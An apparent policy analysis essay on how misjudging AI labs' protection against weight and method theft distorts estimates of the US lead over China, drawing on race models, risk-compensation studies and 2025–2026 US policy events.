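Anthropic does not account for theft of model weights. It calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage" and describes Chinese state hacking of corporations and government agencies, but it never considers that the same hackers might copy a model from a lab. The closest it comes is a remark in the favorable scenario that advanced AI will help make intellectual property and communications networks more secure. None of its policy recommendations concerns the security of the labs.

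There are reasonable explanations. The paper is about what policymakers should do, and protecting weights is partly the companies' job. Anthropic also called its estimates of today's lead uncertain, and 12 to 24 months is what it thinks possible under favorable policy, not a forecast. But Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hold back, and in a risk report three months later it acknowledged gaps in its defenses against state hackers. Readers who take 12 to 24 months as the lead that good policy would secure are assuming, probably without noticing, that nobody steals the weights.

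With the illustrative odds of 50 percent a year, Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months becomes about 10 to 14.5 months. The policies also add less to the lead. Suppose closing both channels would lengthen China's catch-up time from seven months to 24. An official who puts the odds of theft at 5 percent a year would expect the policies to add 16 months to the lead, but at the true odds of 50 percent they would add eight.

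Export controls and lab security therefore depend on each other. A rival that can no longer buy chips or distill models has more reason to steal weights, so theft might become more likely. But a shortage of chips would make a stolen model harder to use. If the delay d were six months rather than two, the expected lead over a rival two years behind would be 17.2 months at the true odds instead of 14.5.

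### Why theft might cost less

A thief who is short of chips can run a stolen model but, unlike the lab that built it, cannot offer it to millions of users or use it across an economy. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the lead that matters is the economic use of AI, theft would shorten it much less than the theft-adjusted figure implies.

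A spy agency that wanted a stolen model for a narrow use such as hacking would need far fewer chips and would gain a lot immediately. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 exploit tasks, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none. The lead over China may be short in months, but the difference in what the models can do is large enough to make a theft worthwhile.

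The theft-adjusted lead also applies to only one model. The lab that lost it will usually have a better one within months, so a thief without continued access soon falls behind again. The thief can modify and build on the copy, as Toner pointed out, which narrows the gap, but a single theft is better understood as a temporary setback than as the permanent end of a lead.

Finally, China might catch up quickly with no theft at all. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators that Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress rested solely on theft. She accepted the strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but distillation can only speed up or replace some phases of development, chiefly the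 creation of training data. She thought it unlikely to be the primary reason that Chinese companies follow so closely, and considered other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, at least as important.

This contradicts the House Homeland Security Committee's later claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on extraction from American models. Toner was cautious, saying that public information does not show how significant distillation is. Epoch AI reached a compatible conclusion from technical evidence. It found hints that distillation can make training several times more efficient. It also estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about four billion are enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It guessed that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but does not eliminate it. Epoch AI called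 the evidence "patchy" and thought that computing power would decide most of the competition.

If Toner is right, curbing distillation would lengthen the lead by less than its advocates hope, and a lead of 24 months is unlikely unless chip controls account for most of it. If the lead is shorter, theft can reduce it by less. Officials who are optimistic about both the labs' security and the effect of export controls therefore risk the largest error in estimating the lead.

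### Why theft might cost more

Stolen algorithmic secrets shorten L itself. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen method gives a rival a "generative advantage" because the rival can apply it to successive generations of models. Their example is training from human feedback, which made chatbots far more useful. A rival that had learned the method before its inventors published it would have received no finished model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterward.

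Methods matter so much because they substitute for computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The RAND researchers write that stealing such methods could let an adversary make years of progress in less time. They don't estimate the impact of any particular theft, and they note that stolen methods are of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. China has the engineers, but its shortage of chips limits what it can do with stolen methods, as it does with stolen weights. Many methods also lose their value within weeks or months as others discover them independently.

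A single theft can also yield both weights and methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a thief may also learn something about building the model's successor. The stolen model can also assist with that research. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that leading companies' use of their best AI systems to speed up their own research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. A thief could use the stolen model in the same way, although running many copies as research assistants takes chips, which China is short of. To the extent that this sped up the thief's research, the leader's next release would not restore the lead.

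Confidence in a lab's security is an especially poor guide to the risk that its methods will be stolen. The RAND researchers rate the protection of weights and the protection of methods on separate scales, and they think a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights while staying at level 2 on methods. An official could hear an accurate and reassuring briefing on how a lab protects its weights and learn nothing about how it protects its methods.

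Suppose that this official rightly puts the odds of stolen weights at 5 percent a year and expects China to need 24 months to catch up on its own. The official would then expect a lead of 23.0 months. If stolen methods cut China's catch-up time to 18 months, the expected lead is 17.5 months, even though the official was right about the weights. If the odds of stolen weights are also 50 percent a year instead of 5 percent, the expected lead falls to 12.4 months.

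## Whether a longer believed lead makes a country race or slow down

Officials who overestimate their country's lead because they trust the labs' security could either speed up or slow down. No public record shows an official making this choice with lab security in mind, so the evidence comes from argument, formal models, one online experiment and the American response to two events.

### Why secure weights can encourage racing

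Lab security affects how much a country gains by winning the AI race. If a rival can copy the winner's model within weeks, the winner's lead is brief, and neither country has much reason to spend heavily or accept danger to finish first. Secure weights let the winner keep the model to itself, so the country that comes second loses more. Better security in American labs could therefore push China, as well as the United States, to race harder.

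Patents work similarly, since companies invest more in an invention if others can't copy it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on economists' models of patent races from the 1970s and 1980s. It breaks the decision to race into discounting (caring less about later gains and losses), the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Confidence in lab security mainly affects the contest.

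The argument that the risk of theft discourages racing fits a government that wants a military advantage better than it fits the companies that now largely set the pace of AI development. Companies build AI mostly to sell it, and a foreign spy agency with a secret copy doesn't take their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept training larger models while their defenses were probably at or below SL3, so the risk of theft does not seem to have discouraged them much.

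Security also changes over time, and weak security early on can cause a race later. Suppose a lab with weak defenses trains a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and China steals it. The US government then locks down the lab, but China's research is now faster too, so the United States rushes to build something much more powerful to get ahead again. If the lab had been secure from the start, the government would have had a longer lead, a stronger position in negotiations and less reason to hurry.

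### Why a secure lead leaves room for caution

A lab that is 12 months ahead can spend three months testing a new model and still be nine months ahead. But if a rival steals the model on the day training ends, it can start using the model while the lab is still testing. The problem is worst for models that speed up AI research, because a rival that uses its copy right away gains on a lab that is holding back its own.

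A secure lead lets a government be cautious without falling behind, but the government still has to want to be cautious. One that values speed for its own sake can use the whole lead to go faster.

Strong security also has drawbacks, which officials may miss if they think the labs already have it. At SL5, researchers would wait for approval to run experiments, share results with fewer colleagues and have limited use of the newest models. These limits would slow model improvement, as Brianna Rosen warned, and could slow safety research even more, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available in many ways, which requires wide access. If only one company accepts these limits, it risks falling behind its competitors.

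If strict security slowed American research by a quarter for two years while China kept its pace, a 12-month lead would shrink to six months. At the earlier section's illustrative 50 percent annual odds of theft, leaving the labs insecure would shorten the lead by only about 2.4 months. A government that cared only about the length of its lead might then prefer weak security. A government that wanted slower development anyway would see the delay as a benefit.

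### How a leader chooses its level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Many later models extend it. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, a disaster ruins everyone.

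A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team hates to lose. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021).

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, written Δ:

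1. The leader chooses a safety level s.
2. The runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff would be its own safety level, so at most s − Δ.
3. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. Cutting corners therefore pays for the runner-up when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e.
5. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it sets s at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

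With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to drop its safety level below 0.2, for a payoff of at most 0.2. Losing gives it half of the leader's 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by dropping that low. The leader therefore wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut that chance to 20 percent, and a lead of 0.5 would eliminate it.

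No government would knowingly accept a 60 percent chance of ruin, and nobody can convert a lead of 0.2 into months, so the model is useful mainly for showing what raises or lowers risk. Governments might accept smaller risks, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

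This part of the model supports the case for caution, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. But it holds enmity fixed, and secure weights make losing worse as well as lengthening the lead.

### Adding theft to the model

Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In their extension of the Armstrong model, sharing the prize makes losing less bad relative to winning. This has the same effect as lower enmity, so the companies choose more safety. Theft also forces a winner to share, but without its consent.

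Suppose the runner-up has a 50 percent chance of stealing the winner's finished system, and that a stolen copy would make up for half of what it loses by coming second. Its expected loss from coming second then falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety to 0.53 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 47 percent. If the chance of theft is only 5 percent, the leader's safety is 0.41, almost the same as with no theft at all. Secure weights make the race more dangerous in this example because the runner-up loses more by coming second and so will take more risk to win.

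But a rival can also steal models before the race ends, which shortens the lead. In the example, theft reduces the harm from losing by 25 percent. If it also shortens the lead by more than 25 percent, to below 0.15, the leader chooses less safety than it would if nothing could be stolen. Whether security encourages racing or caution therefore depends on whether theft reduces the lead or the harm from losing by a larger percentage.

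In the previous section's calculations, theft at 50 percent annual odds cut the expected lead by about 10 percent when the rival was seven months behind, 20 percent at 12 months and 40 percent at two years. If months stand in for the model's measure of capability, these figures roughly suggest that better security would encourage racing at today's gaps and caution at the longer ones in Anthropic's projection. The 25 percent threshold depends on my assumption about what a stolen copy is worth, and a different value could reverse the result for any of these leads.

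*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium. The size of the winner's advantage is an explicit variable, and a country that loses safely gets a payoff of 1 minus that advantage. Theft would reduce the advantage.

The analysis so far leaves out the danger that a thief runs the stolen copy carelessly, without its safeguards. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's conduct affects everyone's safety. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the danger, so it invests less in safety. Weak lab security would create these conditions by giving the loser a powerful system to mishandle.

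### When the leader is wrong

So far both sides have known the true gap. Suppose instead that the leader trusts its labs' security and believes its lead is 0.2, but the rival has secretly stolen enough to cut it to 0.1. Enmity is 0.5, as before. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, expecting that the rival would have to drop below 0.2 to win. But the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which gives it a payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.2 if it loses. It overtakes the leader, and the chance of disaster is about 70 percent.

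If the leader had known the truth, it would have cut its own safety to 0.2 and won, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. Instead, its misplaced confidence leads it to spend time it doesn't have on caution, so it loses the race but makes the world slightly safer. Officials would see this as a serious failure, although a neutral country might prefer it.

Overconfidence can also have the opposite effect and make the leader take more risk than it needs to. Suppose the lead really is 0.2, but the leader wrongly believes that nobody could steal the finished system. It expects a desperate rival and chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival actually has a 50 percent chance of stealing the system, which makes it less desperate, so the leader could have won with a safety level of 0.53. The leader accepts an extra 13 percentage points of disaster risk, and if it wins, it still has a 50 percent chance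 of having to share the prize.

The same belief about security can therefore make a country too cautious if thieves have already reduced its lead, or not cautious enough if they are likely to steal the winning system at the end of the race.

### How much the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether a race is safer when the teams know where they stand. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

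| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know where it stands gains little from cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, while teams that know both capabilities take risks when they are close. Full knowledge is less safe than private knowledge in the first row and safer in the second.

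In the model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so a small advantage only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A team ahead by 0.1 in performance wins about 65 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 6 and more than 99 percent at a decisiveness of 50.

In one model of an AI race, more decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to succeed. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the plotted case, which assumes high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. Learning the true gap in capabilities can calm both sides if it is wide or make them reckless if it is narrow. If AI progress depends heavily on luck, the calming effect is stronger, and a correct estimate of the lead would usually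 make the race safer.

In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded by building rapidly. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

The race to launch the first satellite is a closer match for a leader that overrates its position. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, so President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American program a low priority. The surprise of Sputnik in October 1957 led him to make speed a priority again, and an American satellite followed in January 1958. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, and the surprise did not come from theft in either one.

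*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models how the size of the gap between rivals affects the danger. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this model assumes each side knows the other's capabilities, so it doesn't cover mistaken beliefs. The model does imply that, between bitter rivals, a theft from an AI lab could reduce the risk of a shared disaster by closing the gap.

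### An experiment on being ahead and behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency.

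A player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out the winner's earnings, rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

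The strongest pattern was imitation. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the race was level, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80 percent. There was weaker evidence that position mattered. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included the player's first choice in the game, and not significant (p = 0.113) without it.

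The estimates also suggest that the effect disappears among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe. For them, a longer lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. A leader already taking risks may therefore see its lead as a reason to continue.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their main findings were exploratory, that the race was short and stylized, and that their analysis does not isolate cause and effect, so the paper's title is too strong. An Unsafe choice in the game endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Nobody could steal anything, and participants could see each other's exact progress, so the experiment can't show what people do when they only think they are ahead. It gives mild support to the idea that people who know they are ahead take fewer risks.

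### The Manhattan Trap

A secure lead might also provoke the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines proposals for a crash American program to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Advocates assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the ability to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption to show what follows from it.

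If foreign spies can steal the program's work, rivals keep pace and the program gains little. Perfect security would remove that risk but create a risk of war, because a rival such as China would face permanent military inferiority and might attack before the system is finished. It could strike data centers or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

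Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not try to stop a US superintelligence program. The rival might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The program might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think it could win, but that would require a race so close that it left no time for safety.

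The dilemma depends more on what China believes about the security of American labs than on what the United States believes. China might attack a program that it wrongly thought was secure, or tolerate one that it had secretly penetrated. American officials who overestimate their labs' security might also expect an attack that China has no need to launch.

The dilemma's two branches are less separate in practice than in the argument. A spy agency may steal some things and miss others, or need months to use what it takes. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could be suicidal, and Katzke and Futerman admit that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker as much as superintelligence would. They also say that gradual progress would probably let other countries keep up, in which case no country would gain a decisive advantage and the dilemma would largely go away.

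One of their examples shows how much can depend on the odds of theft. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. It should therefore build, if we ignore the chance that China steals the finished system. Now suppose a theft would be half as bad as losing control. A 5 percent chance of theft raises the expected harm of building to the equivalent of a 12 percent chance of losing control, so the United States should still build. A 50 percent chance of theft raises it to about 33 percent, so the United States should wait. An official who thought the chance of theft was 5 percent when it was really 50 percent would wrongly choose to race.

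### Whether both countries could slow down together

Katzke and Futerman argue that countries would prefer mutual restraint and race only because they expect the other to race. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

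Secure weights increase a country's payoff from racing while its rival holds back. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the country needs to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it is worth holding back itself. If it rises above 10, racing is better whatever the rival does. Confidence in lab security could therefore mean that trust is no longer enough to prevent a race and enforcement is needed.

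Whether rivals race also depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as they advance it. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, they never push the technology beyond a certain point. If they find out too slowly, each may race forever because it expects the other to, and disaster is then certain. If the companies have too little trust that their rival is rational, every outcome ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh write that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

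Lab security may delay when rival countries learn of a lab's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar delay, in which others see a company's internal capabilities only some time after it develops them. Spies now give each country some idea of what the other is doing, and a lab that shut them out completely would also make it harder to prove that it had slowed down. But a government could keep the weights secure and still allow inspections, which Katzke and Futerman think could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI work.

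### DeepSeek and the call to slow down

In January 2025, Americans suddenly came to think their AI lead was shorter than they had believed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, whose published results were close to those of OpenAI's best public model. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and said the country had to focus on competing to win. The investor Marc Andreessen compared R1's release to Sputnik.

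This fits the idea that a country races harder when its lead seems to shrink. But Trump had already chosen speed before the shock. He revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on January 20, his first day in office, and on January 23 he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The episode is also weak evidence about theft, since the shock came from a model that a rival published, not from a stolen one.

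The opposite case came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside the labs, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Two days later, Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. The Associated Press reported that by the end of the month he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

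Trump had described the United States as "way ahead" of China only a month earlier, but his preference for speed looks much the same as in January 2025, when the lead seemed to be disappearing. If a long lead made leaders cautious, he should have become more open to slowing down. His unchanged preference is consistent with confidence encouraging a race, but he might also favor speed whatever he believed about the lead or the labs.

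Amodei's position does not fit the simplest version of the other argument, in which a leader that fears theft can't risk waiting. He asked for a slower pace a month after Anthropic acknowledged gaps in its security. But most of what he asked for depended on others slowing down too. Fudenberg and Koh quote him and Demis Hassabis saying at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that it was "very hard" to have an enforceable agreement. The only step in his September proposal that Anthropic took unilaterally was the one that did not require it to give up any of its lead.

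## Whether trust in lab security weakens other safeguards

Officials who trust the labs to protect their models might relax other precautions, such as testing models before release or restricting chip sales to China. This would be risk compensation, which economists have studied mainly in drivers. They have disagreed since the 1970s about how large the effect is.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

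In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to install seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windshields and other safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman wanted to know how many lives the rules had saved. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant estimated how many people would have died without the rules, compared this with the actual death toll, and could not find any benefit.

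Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, concluded that drivers had probably responded to safety regulation by taking more risks. Speeding or following closely saves time but causes more crashes. If a seat belt makes each crash less harmful, drivers have less reason to avoid these risks and tend to take more of them.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, wrote this reasoning as a formula. In simplified form, a driver chooses the speed s that maximizes

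V(s) − P(s) × L

where V(s) is the value of the time saved, P(s) is the chance of an accident with injuries, and L is what the injuries cost. An airbag lowers L, so a little extra speed that was not worth the danger before now is. The formula does not settle how much protection the driver trades away. Some drivers might keep all the added safety, others might use it all to go faster, and a few might end up less safe than before.

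Officials who overrate lab security are like a driver who doesn't know their airbag is faulty. Early engineering estimates suggested that an airbag would cut the chance of injury in an accident by 20 percent. If a driver with a working airbag saves time by driving in a way that causes 25 percent more accidents, their overall risk of injury is the same as without an airbag (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If the airbag is faulty, the same driving raises that risk by 25 percent.

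Accounts of Peltzman's result differ on who bore the extra risk. In the interview he said that accidents became more common but less harmful, so the number of driver deaths did not change. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes a summary in which deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians and motorcyclists by enough to cancel the gain. If the summary is right, drivers passed some of their risk to people the rules did not protect. A government that took more risk with AI because it trusted its labs' security would also expose other countries to that risk, though they had no say in the decision.

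### How much of the safety gain drivers give up

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* argues that the rules did reduce deaths and that the evidence does not support his theory of how drivers behave. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the safety devices prevented much more harm than those risks caused. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found enough extra risk-taking to matter, although their estimate was imprecise.

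These researchers mostly compared national or state death rates, which cannot show who bought the safer cars. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, yet neither had a statistically significant effect on accidents or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had responded to the added safety by driving faster.

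The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The study did not measure drivers' speed, and its original sample contained 614 accidents that damaged only property but just 32 with a possible or definite injury. An airbag that cut injuries by a fifth would have prevented only a handful of those, too few to detect. Drivers may also have used antilock brakes badly, which would hide the brakes' benefit even if drivers took no extra risks.

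Racing drivers seem to show the effect more clearly. A 2010 study quoted by Econlib found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries in NASCAR, the American stock car series, while accidents per race rose. The drivers took more risks but were still much safer than before.

Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect, but in fact some critics reject the theory too. Still, Winston and colleagues note that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behavior. If officials behave like drivers, trust in lab security would weaken other safeguards somewhat, but the studies of drivers don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

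### Whether officials resemble drivers

Peltzman's reasoning applies when people notice the protection, gain something from taking more risk, and control how much risk they take.

Lab security can make officials feel safer only if they notice it, and often they don't. A driver can see a seat belt, but no lab publishes its RAND security level. Most of the officials who have discussed lab security doubt it.

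People may not always need to notice a safeguard for it to make them bolder. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. Those in helmets took more risks on laboratory tasks in which a helmet could not protect them. An atmosphere of security, with guards and classified briefings, might likewise make officials bolder even if they have no definite belief about the labs. But experiments on unconscious influence often fail to replicate, and studies of cyclists have mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites research in which helmets did not change cyclists' speed, and other research in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet.

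Officials gain from accepting risk because faster AI development promises growth, military advantage and the support of a rich industry. The gain is limited because voters worry about jobs and electricity bills, and an official who loosens a safeguard before a disaster may take the blame.

Officials decide on regulation and export rules, while companies decide how quickly to train models and how well to guard them. Peltzman's reasoning applies better to lab executives than to officials, because executives know how good their security is, profit from speed and can change their own precautions directly.

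Trust in one safeguard is a reason to relax another only if both address the same danger. Seat belts, for example, make speeding safer because they protect people in the crashes that speeding causes. Securing a model's weights does not stop a paying customer from using the released model to plan an attack, so an official who trusts lab security has no direct reason to drop tests for that danger.

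### Companies and cyber insurance

Governments make decisions through committees, budgets and lobbying, so companies may be a better comparison than drivers. Insurance against hacking, like lab security, lets an organization worry less about an attack.

Oyima-Antseleve (2023), in *Ahead of the Breach*, compared insurance with measured defenses at American companies in the S&P 1500 stock index. Companies seemed to buy insurance instead of improving their defenses, and insured companies had riskier systems and were more prone to attacks. But insurance may not have caused this, since companies that know they are vulnerable have the most reason to buy it.

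Some companies may also see little reason to improve their defenses, with or without insurance. Hackers who broke into the retailer Target in 2013 cost it $252 million, but insurance and tax deductions reduced its loss to $105 million, about 0.1 percent of its annual sales.

Boonen, Feng and Tong (2025) found the opposite in a mathematical model of connected companies that can infect one another. Insurance and investment in security are complements in the model, so an increase in one makes the other more attractive. A government might likewise strengthen lab security and other safeguards together, as parts of the same effort.

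Insurers also know that customers may become careless once they are covered. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes how they inspect a company's defenses before covering it, charge less if it takes more care, and refuse claims if it failed to take reasonable precautions. No one does this for a government that relies on a lab's security. If a lab overstates its security and a model is stolen, the lab does not have to compensate the country for the lost lead.

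The insurance evidence may better fit the reverse effect in American policy, with confidence in the country's lead in chips weakening lab security. An official might think that this lead would limit the damage from a theft, as insurance limits a company's losses, and so see less need to secure the labs.

### Which safeguards trust could displace

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Reason to relax it if the labs seem secure |
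|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Misuse by customers, dangerous behavior by the model | Weak, since secure weights don't make a released model safer |
| Limits on who can reach the weights | Spies and disloyal employees | Strong, if other defenses seem sufficient |
| Reporting of security incidents | Thefts that a lab discovers but keeps quiet | Strong, since officials would expect little to report |
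| Controls on chip exports | A rival that trains its own models or runs stolen ones | Partial, since a rival can still train its own |

A long, secure lead also leaves room for testing, so a fall in testing would be weak evidence of risk compensation. Strong evidence would be an official dropping reporting rules because they considered the labs safe.

Chip controls are partly a backup for lab security, because a thief who is short of chips takes longer to use a stolen model. In the earlier example of a rival two years behind, lengthening that delay from two months to six added 2.7 months to the expected lead when the annual chance of theft was 50 percent. An official who puts the chance at 5 percent would expect a gain of only 0.3 months. Officials who trust the labs too much would therefore miss most of the value of chip controls as a backup, though not their larger benefit of slowing China's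 development of its own models.

### The executive order that Trump postponed

Trump called off an Oval Office signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before it was due to take place on May 21, 2026. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order* reported that he also said the order "could have been a blocker", but did not identify the provisions he disliked.

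The draft order already required little of companies. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* says an early version would have compelled them to share advanced models with the government before release, but the White House had since made this voluntary. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly told Trump that even a voluntary system could slow the industry. White House officials were surprised, partly because Sacks had said he could accept the order.

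Trump signed a revised order on June 2, 12 days after the postponement. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called its text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences from the draft. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, down from 90, and the Commerce Secretary gained a role in consultations. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

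The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers models with advanced hacking skills, but it does not require developers to secure their weights, meet a security standard or report a theft. It mentions theft once, in a policy clause about protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Its passages on cyber defense concern government computers, hospitals, banks and utilities. It does call for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when a developer gives the government access to a model, which addresses the risk of a leak through that access but not existing weaknesses in the labs.

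An order like this could reflect trust in the labs, but it could also reflect simple opposition to regulation, since it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The drafters also had a reason to leave out AI theft, because Congress had already told the NSA to write guidance on preventing it.

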